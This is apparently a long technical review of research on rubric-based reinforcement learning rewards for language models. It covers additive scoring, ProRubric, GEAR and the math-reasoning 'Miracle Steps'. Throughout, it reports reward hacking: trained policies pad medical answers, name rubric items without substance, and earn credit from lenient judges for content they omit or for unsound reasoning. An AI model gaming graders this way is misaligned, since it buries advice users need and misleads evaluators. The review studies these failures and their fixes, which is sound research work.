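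Two physician criteria apply to the fever question. The answer should recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or hiding the referral in verbose text. It should also either ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each likely situation. The policy trained on the additive reward wrote an answer of 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged to meet neither criterion. The policy trained on the paper's repaired reward wrote an answer of 5,277 characters that met both.

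The paper includes this example because it is clear, so it is little evidence of how often such failures occur. It does illustrate how answers usually fail here: the advice may be somewhere in the answer, but a worried parent would have to find it. In another example from the paper, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

### Testing the incentive before training

If the additive reward favors padding, this should be visible in the scores of edited answers, with no training at all. The experimenters took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of change at a time, and recorded the effect on the additive reward, again out of 100:

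| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a specific item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unwarranted, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains about 6 points if the two effects are additive. The paper concludes that the reward "buys recognizable entities, not substance". Its appendix supports only the first half of this claim, because adding real but unrequested substance raised the score three times as much as naming an item. Both additions raise the score, but naming an item takes less knowledge.

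Deleting the advice lowered the reward by an average of 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changes it, so the deletion had practically no effect. Compensation alone doesn't explain this, because losing one of 30 equally weighted criteria should still lower the reward by 3.3 points. The smaller loss suggests that in most cases the deletion changed no verdict. The answer may have repeated the advice elsewhere, the rubric may not have included it, or the judge may have overlooked its absence. Changing the aggregation barely helped, since deletion lowered the reward by only 0.8 points when the same criteria had to hold in groups and by 2.2 points under the full repair.

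### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of the collapse, the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B, changing one part of the setup at a time. The table includes their main controls and, for comparison, several versions of the repaired reward, which they call ProRubric.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
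| Additive reward | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Additive, one extra criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
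| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, weak KL penalty (0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the limit on answer length cut the average answer by 42 percent but raised appropriateness by only about one point. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so a much shorter limit might have helped.

The experimenters tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned credit for needless tests into a small penalty. Appropriateness fell slightly, to 25.3. The reweighting was moderate, however. Only 13.5 percent of the criteria were tagged as critical, so if all weights had started out equal, the critical ones would still have made up less than half of the total weight, about 38 percent.

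A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model. With the additive reward, a penalty of 0.01 lowered coverage without restoring much appropriateness. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's and answers were nearly as short as before training. According to the paper, the penalty works only by stopping learning, which is a fair summary of the additive reward's results. With ProRubric, a penalty of 0.01 gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, a better compromise than the additive reward reached at any strength.

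GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, scored the same answers much more strictly than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but ranked the policies in nearly the same order. It gave the untrained model 33.7, the additive policy 14.4, the grouped criteria 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3. Scores from Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, fell much less under additive training, from 78.0 to 69.8. These comparisons make it unlikely that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preferences created the collapse. They do not test whether the training judge, Doubao-mini, contributed to it, because every run used Doubao-mini's rewards. It may well have contributed, since after additive training Doubao-lite passed about 45 percent of the physician criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from 27.5 percent before training.

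One control kept the wording of the original criteria but put them into a few groups and told the judge that all criteria in a group must hold. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The three runs ranged from 31.9 to 38.8, a wider spread than in most other conditions, but even the lowest beat the best additive run, which scored 28.4.

When the judge gave one overall rating for the whole list of criteria, as in the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues, the model scored 36.7, with hardly any variation between runs. This recovered 38 percent of the loss. The 8B model scored 47.6 with this method, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the additive reward.

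The last two controls are the best evidence that adding up points for separate criteria contributes to the loss, because neither changes the wording of the criteria. But they leave about 60 percent of the loss unexplained, and something other than the separate scoring must account for at least part of that.

Another comparison rules out the training data as the cause of the lower appropriateness scores under reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised the 4B model's appropriateness to 66.3, far above every policy trained by reinforcement learning. It also matched ProRubric on HealthBench's own score, at 35.1 against 34.7. But it did worse elsewhere, for example dropping 5.7 points on MedQA. For a developer who cares only about medical consultations, this simpler method did better than any of the rewards.

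### How much of it is length?

Longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics because they have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers and found that both scored higher as their answers grew, though it cautions that such prompts change content as well as length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers that met more presence criteria were also longer, but the paper does not claim that the correlation is causal.

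*Baichuan-M2* (2025), the report on a medical language model, notes the same habit in training, where answers optimized against rubrics tend to "cover everything". To counter this, the developers reward brevity, but only in answers that score well and only once the group's scores are high enough. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), by contrast, rubric training shortened the average medical answer from 683 to 364 tokens, although the paper warns that short answers can take shortcuts too.

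All this helps explain why coverage rises but not why appropriateness falls, since extra length does not necessarily hurt an answer on the consensus criteria. OpenAI's length adjustment for these criteria is only 0.20 points per 500 characters, and it also corrects for a slight advantage to longer answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,171 characters on these questions and scored 95.8 before adjustment. That score comes from a different judge and a far stronger model, so it shows only that a fairly long answer can do well.

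Better evidence comes from two policies in the table whose answers were almost equally long. The additive policy averaged 11,700 characters and scored 26.0 for appropriateness, while ProRubric with graded credit averaged 11,500 characters and scored 36.3. Length therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the rewards. It may still explain much of what remains after the repair, because every policy that scored near 50 averaged fewer than 5,000 characters.

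Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, offer a rival account of the same failure. In their view, a rubric score measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, and ignores precision, the share of the answer that is worth including. They divide each answer into units of about a sentence and have a judge decide which units are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of recall and precision. In its equally weighted form this is

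2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has recall and precision of 0.6 each. Padding raises the recall to 0.7 but halves the precision to 0.3. The additive reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while the combined reward falls from 0.6 to 0.42.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. The model trained on coverage alone won 10.6 percent of the comparisons, while the model trained with the precision term won 68.0 percent, at similar coverage. The recall term still used the weighted sum, so a weighted sum need not cause the collapse as long as another part of the reward penalizes useless additions.

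A result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports this account. The experimenters kept the additive reward and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The criterion carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, or a fifth of the total in a rubric with four groups. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with the grouped criteria. The paper excludes the criterion from its proposed method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria. That overlap is a good reason not to count the gain as a fair win, but the result still shows that changing the criteria can raise appropriateness about as much as changing how they combine.

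### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric turns the grouping into a general method. Before training, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that correspond to phases of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. In the formula below, q is 1 if the answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it does not. For a penalty criterion, complying means avoiding the bad behavior. A group's result S is the product of its q values, so one failure makes it zero, and the group's weight W is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. With K groups, the reward is

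R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

This changes what the policy gains from improving at a single criterion. If the criteria hold independently of one another, a small increase in the chance of meeting one raises the expected reward at a rate of

(the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that all other criteria in the group hold)

Suppose a group of five equally weighted criteria makes up a quarter of the reward. Under the additive reward, meeting one criterion adds 0.25/5 = 0.05, whatever happens to the others. Under ProRubric, meeting one adds little if the others are often missed, and adds the most when it is the only one missing. The average gain is 0.25 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.016, if each of the other four is met half the time, and about 0.16 if each is met 90 percent of the time.

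The experiment did not confirm that the repair works this way. During training, the model was more likely to complete a group when one criterion was missing than when more were, but the same was true under the additive reward. The judge also reads a paragraph describing a whole group and returns one verdict, rather than calculating a product.

Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses can penalize behavior that no criterion mentions. In the experiment on edited answers, a needless high-risk test lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points but did not lower the additive reward. Naming an item raised ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the additive reward.

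The car accident rubric's 32 criteria become four groups: emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that misses the emergency can no longer make up for it with other points in the first group. But the rubric still adds the group scores together, so an answer can fail emergency recognition completely and earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent. Possible causes count for twice as much as emergency recognition only because more of the criteria were about them. The failure clause for emergency recognition is also oddly strict in one respect, because it voids the group if the answer doesn't say that the patient should not eat or drink.

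The choice of groups also matters in the dose example. Suppose the correct dose, the drug class and the side effects form one group worth 9 points, and the advice to see a doctor and the layout form another worth 3. A complete correct answer earns 12/12, while the thorough answer with the wrong dose and the answer that declines each earn 3/12. The terse answer with only the correct dose completes neither group and earns nothing. Across these four answers, GRPO gives the complete answer an advantage of +1.67, the wrong answer −0.33 and the terse correct one −1.00. The wrong answer is no longer reinforced, which is an improvement, but it still ranks above the terse correct one.

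Other fixes enforce priorities more strictly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also objects that a weighted sum makes all gains "mutually compensatory", and it sets the whole reward to zero if an answer clearly fails any essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of prerequisites between criteria to withhold credit, while ProRubric doesn't use such a graph.

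### What the repair leaves unsolved

In the 4B model, ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the additive policy and 54.1 for the untrained model. Its coverage was slightly higher than the additive policy's, and its MedQA score of 65.1 was level with the untrained model's. In the 8B model, ProRubric scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 62.5 for the untrained model. Even with ProRubric, then, training made the answers worse by the physicians' standard. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs where it picked a winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 percent.

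The paper attributes the remaining loss to adding scores across groups, which still rewards extra material. ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

It is also unclear how much the particular design contributes. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the typical difference between runs. Judging each group of criteria on a four-level scale worked as well as requiring all or nothing, so the paper does not claim that strict conjunction is better. Merging all the criteria into a single group gave 36.9, but coverage was lower because about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers then received identical rewards, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. One overall rating did as well as ProRubric in medicine and required no regrouping. None of these variants scores each criterion separately and adds up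 the results.

### Science, conversation and writing

The experimenters also trained separate policies for science, general conversation and writing. HealthBench's criteria do not apply to these fields, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 200 answers per field on four general questions: whether the answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user, leaves out useless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained model.

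| Field | Additive reward | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Conversation | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In conversation, one overall rating recovered most of the loss, compared with only 38 percent in medicine. In science, using the same criteria in groups or for one overall rating, or rewriting them one by one, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. The paper suggests that a long list of such demands overburdens the judge unless someone condenses it first. So in science, the wording of the criteria matters as well as the aggregation.

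Whether the science answers got worse depends on the judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the additive policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because their completeness outweighed their length. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90 percent of the pairs it decided. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage, the additive policy scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

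The improvement in writing is the hardest result to reconcile with the paper's explanation. In writing, the additive reward gave 18.9 points for unrequested material, slightly more than in conversation, and that material lowered the relevance score more than in any other field. Based on the test on edited answers, we would expect a decline, yet the trained policy improved by 16 points. The paper suggests that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but a follow-up test found that placement made little difference to the reward. The rubrics also differ between fields. Science has about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other fields have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four fields, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

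## Credit for a criterion whose prerequisite has failed

ProRubric makes each criterion in a group depend on all the others, but dependence often goes only one way. Suppose the rubric in the dose example also gave 2 points for explaining how to measure the dose. The thorough wrong answer tells the patient how far to fill the syringe, so a judge that looks only at this criterion would correctly pass it. The answer now earns 9 of 14 points, although instructions for measuring the wrong dose are worse than no instructions.

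False credit propagation occurs when a criterion raises or lowers the reward even though the condition that would justify this does not hold. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* gives the example of a criterion for using evidence well. If an answer builds a careful argument on a false figure, a judge may reasonably pass its use of evidence and fail its facts. The mistake comes from the weighted sum, which adds credit for the use of evidence whether or not the facts are right.

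This problem is narrower than the compensation in the original dose example. A drug's class and side effects are the same at any dose, so credit for them does not depend on getting the dose right. Removing the false credit would cut the 2 points for measuring from the wrong answer's score, leaving it with 7, still more than the 5 points for the terse correct answer.

### Prerequisites and activating conditions

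A prerequisite is a criterion that another one builds on. In one of the paper's medical examples, an answer should explain that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal and conclude that low potassium is probably not the main cause of the symptoms. The conclusion deserves little credit without the explanation, so the explanation is a strong prerequisite. A weak prerequisite only supports the criterion that builds on it. For example, advice to use warm compresses makes most sense after the answer has suggested a muscle strain, but it may deserve some credit without that suggestion.

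An activation relation determines whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for omitting a disclaimer about medical uncertainty makes sense only if the answer gives clinical advice. An answer that explains how to book an appointment should not lose points for omitting one.

Another of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. The penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the judge finds that the answer mentions the patient's pregnancy. An answer that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug is therefore not penalized. The penalty should have applied whenever the patient was pregnant, whether or not the answer mentioned it.

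### How GEAR discounts a criterion

The paper's repair is GEAR, short for Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards. Before training, a language model reads each question with its rubric and draws a graph, with arrows from conditions to the criteria that depend on them. During training, the judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1. GEAR treats p as the probability that the answer meets the criterion or, for a penalty, that it makes the mistake. It then goes through the graph, conditions first, and calculates an adjusted score

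q = p × [a₁ + (1 − a₁)λ₁] × [a₂ + (1 − a₂)λ₂] × …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the adjusted scores of the conditions. Each λ is a retention factor, the share of the score that survives if that condition certainly fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activating condition. A criterion without conditions keeps its original score. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

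Suppose the judge gives the conclusion about potassium 0.9 and its strong prerequisite 0.1. The conclusion keeps

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252

A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate, which gives no credit unless the prerequisite passes, would count 0. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, using a threshold of 0.5 for the hard gate.

| Prerequisite's score | Plain sum | GEAR, weak | GEAR, strong | Hard gate |
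|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Now suppose the answer did explain the potassium level correctly, but the judge mistakenly gave the explanation 0.1. Under the plain sum, the mistake affects only the explanation's score. The hard gate also removes all credit for the conclusion, and it would do the same to any other criteria that depended on the explanation.

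GEAR removes 72 percent of the conclusion's credit because the formula cannot distinguish a failed prerequisite from a misjudged one. A confident mistake by the judge does more damage under GEAR than under a plain sum, but less than under a hard gate. GEAR's advantage over the gate is greatest when the judge is unsure. If the prerequisite's score rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the conclusion's score rises from 0.50 to 0.58 under GEAR and from 0 to 0.90 under the gate. With a hard gate, GRPO may reinforce one answer over another because of a trivial difference in the judge's confidence.

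### Plain sum, hard gate and GEAR in training

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal case analysis), which all come with rubrics. Only the aggregation method changed within each comparison. Qwen3-8B judged the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged answers to held-out questions, 500 of them from HealthBench. The scores are averages of three runs.

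| Policy | Aggregation | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard gate | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

GEAR scored higher than the plain sum in all six comparisons, and the hard gate scored lower in all six. The standard deviations between runs were below one point. The order was the same when GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers under the official procedure.

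The placement of the graph's arrows matters. With the arrows rewired at random, Qwen's HealthBench score was 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's score, so lowering the scores of arbitrary criteria does not help. With the correct arrows but a single retention factor for all of them, the score was 60.4, which preserves more than half of GEAR's gain.

These are rubric scores, like the coverage score that rose in the medical study while appropriateness fell. The comparison includes neither a separate measure like appropriateness nor the untrained models, so it cannot rule out a similar decline. The best evidence against a decline is a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, in which people preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 72.9 percent of the pairs that were not ties. According to the paper, however, these preferences reflect how well an answer seemed to fit the rubric, not whether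 experts would consider it correct.

### How much false credit GEAR removes

To measure false credit directly, the experimenters collected cases in which a criterion passed but one of its prerequisites failed. They then measured the credit the criterion still earned as a share of the rubric's positive weight. This leakage averaged 0.0922 under the plain sum, 0.0032 under GEAR (96.5 percent less than under the plain sum) and zero under the hard gate.

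The 96.5 percent reduction in leaked credit is weak evidence about ordinary prerequisites. Under GEAR's formula, a criterion whose only condition is a strong prerequisite keeps at least 20 percent of its score, and one with a weak prerequisite keeps at least 60 percent. The average can fall to 3.5 percent only if most of the leaked credit came from criteria with activating conditions or with several conditions, and the paper does not break the cases down by type. In 300 human-labeled cases, the reduction was smaller, from 0.082 to 0.010.

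An aggregation rule could also eliminate leakage by giving no credit for any dependent criterion. The second diagnostic therefore measures how much of a criterion's score the rule preserved when the criterion and its condition both passed. GEAR preserved only 27 percent and the hard gate 19 percent. In the cases that people labeled, GEAR preserved 65 percent and the hard gate 23 percent.

The hard gate's figures are surprising because the gate should leave a criterion's credit unchanged when its prerequisite passes. The most likely explanation is that another prerequisite failed, either for the same criterion or further up the chain. If so, the gate removed a lot of credit because of verdicts on other criteria, and some of those verdicts were probably wrong.

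### Who checked the graphs

Qwen3-8B drew the graphs and also judged the answers during training. The average HealthBench rubric has 11.5 criteria and 10.9 arrows, or about 54,600 arrows across the 5,000 rubrics. Two people checked a sample of 180 arrows, 60 from each collection. They considered 91.7 percent of them real dependencies, and Qwen3-8B had labeled the type correctly for 87.3 percent of those. So about 80 percent of the sampled arrows were real dependencies with the correct type.

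The paper does not describe the two annotators as physicians or lawyers, and it calls for broader validation by experts. The check also covered only arrows the model had drawn, so it cannot show how many dependencies the model missed. A missing arrow leaves false credit in place. A spurious arrow makes legitimate credit depend on an unrelated verdict, and under a hard gate it can remove all of a criterion's credit, which may be another reason the gate did badly. GEAR still beat the plain sum by 5.9 points when models from outside the Qwen family served as graph builder, training judge and final judge, so its advantage does not depend on the traits of one model family.

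### One verdict or several

In the medical study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping criteria that must all be met worked better than simply adding up their scores, even when the groups kept the criteria's original wording. A hard gate also requires all its criteria to be met, but it did worse here. One difference is that the judge in the medical study reads a whole group and returns one verdict, while for the hard gate it scores each criterion separately and a program combines the results.

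When a judge grades each criterion separately, its mistakes accumulate. Suppose an answer meets five criteria and the judge recognizes each one 90 percent of the time. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it passes the answer on all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A single verdict on the whole group can also be wrong, but one doubtful detail doesn't necessarily decide it. This may explain why the two studies got opposite results, but this is an inference, because the studies also differ in their judges, rubrics and policies.

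One experiment in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* comes close to testing it. The experimenters wrote each condition into the text of the criterion that depends on it, then used the plain sum. The judge thus had to consider the condition and the criterion in the same verdict. Qwen2.5-7B's average over the three benchmarks was:

- **Hard gate:** 64.0
- **Plain sum, original criteria:** 66.4
- **Plain sum, conditions written into the criteria:** 69.9
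- **GEAR:** 72.6

With the same dependencies, moving the condition inside the verdict turned a loss of 2.4 points into a gain of 3.5, which supports the inference. But GEAR also combines separate verdicts afterwards, and it did best, so where the combination happens cannot be the whole explanation.

The hard gate also uses yes-or-no verdicts, while GEAR uses the judge's probabilities. The experimenters tested GEAR with much stronger discounts by raising each retention factor to the fourth power. A strong prerequisite then retains 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2 percent, and a weak one about 13 percent. These discounts are nearly as severe as a hard gate, but this version of GEAR averaged 68.0, four points above the hard gate and still above the plain sum. Much of the gate's loss therefore probably comes from ignoring how sure the judge was. Yes-or-no verdicts are not harmful everywhere, since the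 groups in the medical study used them too.

A hard gate applied after each criterion is judged separately can also be part of a successful system. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, where models answer questions about images, an answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Depending on the training data, policies trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies trained only on the final answer.

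The gate in that system operates under unusually good conditions. The data for training its judge averaged only about three criteria per question, and for 61 percent of these criteria the judge only extracts a value, which a program then checks. Training the judge raised its accuracy on single criteria from 71.7 to 95.0 percent, and the share of answers for which it got the whole rubric right from 51.9 to 87.3 percent. The paper does not report the same training without the gate, so the gate may have contributed nothing to the gain. The result does show that training can succeed with a gate when the verdicts are accurate.

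### Right answers from unsound steps

The reverse form of this failure occurs in mathematics, where a reward for the correct final answer gives credit even if the steps leading to it are wrong. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens and whether a rubric for the reasoning prevents it.

One of their problems describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. A model trained on final answers counted each of the three operations as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. It still gave the correct answer, because every point returns to its starting place after two rounds, and so also after six. This solution received the same reward as a valid one.

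Four annotators examined 680 solutions to 170 competition problems, all from a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers. They sorted the solutions that reached correct answers through unsound reasoning into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 21 were Miracle Steps, the paper's term for a correct result that suddenly appears after confused or invalid work.

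The model may have recalled these results. When it had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top candidates for 83 percent of the solutions with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 percent of the other unsound solutions. This is only a correlation. In the version published in 2026, Yuan, Mang and colleagues attribute the steps more broadly to "answer-recall shortcuts", which include memorization.

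Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems, with instructions to accept any valid method and to require explicit links between steps. A small model trained to imitate Gemini's grading used the rubric to give each solution a single score from 0 to 10. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this score as the reward and, separately, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, with the same settings both times.

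They tested the policies on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has both a correct answer and sound reasoning.

| Training reward | Correct answer in 1,024 tries | Correct answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric for the reasoning | 83.9% | 62.6% |

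The second column shows a large gain, from 8 problems to about 19, but it depends on Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the judge and checked the final solutions. The first column, calculated from the gaps that the paper reports, rose by 26 points and does not have this weakness because it only requires comparing answers. Rewarding the reasoning thus also helped the model find correct answers, even though the rubric score replaced the direct reward for correct answers.

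Allowing 1,024 tries also gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. In a comparison with human annotators, Gemini passed 9 of 304 unsound solutions, or 3 percent. If a policy produced 50 unsound solutions with the correct answer to one problem, and the mistakes were independent, Gemini would have a 78 percent chance of passing at least one. But 8 of the 9 mistakes were on solutions from the policy trained on final answers, so they probably raised that policy's score, which was the lower one, more than the other policy's.

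Gemini was less reliable when it called a solution unsound. The annotators found no fault with 93 of these 388 solutions, about a quarter. The share was similar for both policies, so these false alarms affect the number of errors more than the comparison between the policies.

By Gemini's count, the rubric reward reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions, such as a possible division by zero, from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The paper attributes the increase to longer solutions, which contain more checks and so more chances for error. In the problem with the moving point, the policy trained on the rubric found that two rounds cancel out and derived the correct answer, then made an arithmetic mistake while checking it.

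The small judge also missed many faults. Among solutions with correct answers, 17.6 percent of those it gave full marks, and therefore the full reward, were unsound, compared with 98.2 percent of those it scored 0. Because the judge stayed fixed during training, Yuan and colleagues warn that it could undervalue valid new methods as the policy improved.

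## Credit for content that the answer does not contain

A judge can mark a criterion as met when nothing in the answer meets it. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to go for checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule differs between regions. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer gives no schedule and says only that guidelines vary by region, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

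*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* defines vacuous credit as a high score for a criterion when the answer omits the information or action that the criterion requires. The definition covers only complete omissions, so giving credit to an answer that states the wrong dose is a different mistake. Vacuous credit is one form of a wider problem in the paper, where the training judge passes criteria that stronger judges reject.

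The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench twice, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in the other. Three stronger models scored its answers to separate test questions, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the three-model panel's scores fell. Vacuous credit persisted throughout training, but the researchers do not claim that it grew, so it may not have caused the decline.

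### "Considers" and "asks for"

If a criterion says that the answer "considers the patient's location", the judge has to decide what counts as considering. The remark about regional guidelines arguably qualifies, and because it is true for every patient with a stent, a policy can earn the points with one stock sentence. If the criterion instead says that the answer "asks for the patient's location", the judge can check whether the text contains that question and fail the answer if it doesn't.

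The paper uses the "considers" wording as a hypothetical. In its main example, the rubric already requires the answer to ask, so the judge's misreading is also to blame. Better wording removes one reason for giving undeserved credit, but a careless judge may still give it.

Stricter wording could also deny credit to an answer that gives the schedules for several regions. Such an answer considers the location without asking for it, and it might help the patient more than a question would. The physicians' criterion for the baby with a fever allowed either approach. Under stricter wording, a policy could learn to end every answer by asking where the patient lives, whether or not it matters.

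*Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, includes a prompt for finding criteria that a weak, evasive answer could pass. One of its examples is "Does not fabricate data", which an answer with no data passes. The suggested rewrite requires the answer to compute with the specific values in the question. Another example rewards labeling assumed values as assumptions. The prompt classifies such labels as hedging, and its rewrite requires the answer to state the assumed value and apply it consistently. An answer could do that while presenting the assumption as a fact, so this kind of rewrite can remove a useful signal of doubt.

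### How one false award changes an update

Suppose the rubric for the stent question has four criteria with a total weight of 10: asking where the patient lives (4), giving the usual interval between checkups (3), listing warning signs (2) and having a clear layout (1). The policy samples four answers, and the judge makes one mistake. It gives the first answer the 4 points for asking where the patient lives because the answer mentions regional guidelines.

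| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with the false award | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks that guidelines vary, lists warning signs, clear layout | 3/10 | −1.34 | 7/10 | +1.34 |
| Asks for location, lists warning signs | 6/10 | +1.34 | 6/10 | +0.45 |
| Asks for location, clear layout | 5/10 | +0.45 | 5/10 | −0.45 |
| Gives the interval, clear layout | 4/10 | −0.45 | 4/10 | −1.34 |

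With correct verdicts, GRPO discourages the answer with the stock remark and reinforces both answers that ask for the location. With the false award, GRPO reinforces the answer with the stock remark most strongly and discourages one of the two that ask for the location.

In a group of G answers, a false award of size a raises the group's mean by a/G. The answer that receives it gains a(1 − 1/G) relative to the mean, and every other answer loses a/G. Here, with a = 0.4 and G = 4, the first answer moves from 0.15 below the mean to 0.15 above it. The award turns a negative advantage positive whenever the answer's true reward is less than a(1 − 1/G) below the original mean. If the judge gave the 4 points to all four answers, the criterion would have no effect on their advantages, and both answers that asked for the location would be below the mean.

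*MetaRubric* reports that removing a false award from a recorded group can reverse an advantage in this way, but not how often this happens.

### The deletion test

To test whether awards depend on the required content, the researchers took 1,000 answers that the judge had marked correct during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. For one, it deleted everything needed to meet a particular criterion and kept the generic statements. For the control, it deleted generic statements and kept the required content. Both training judges then scored the originals and the edits with the training prompt. The table shows how many of the original answers' awards remained after each edit.

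| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

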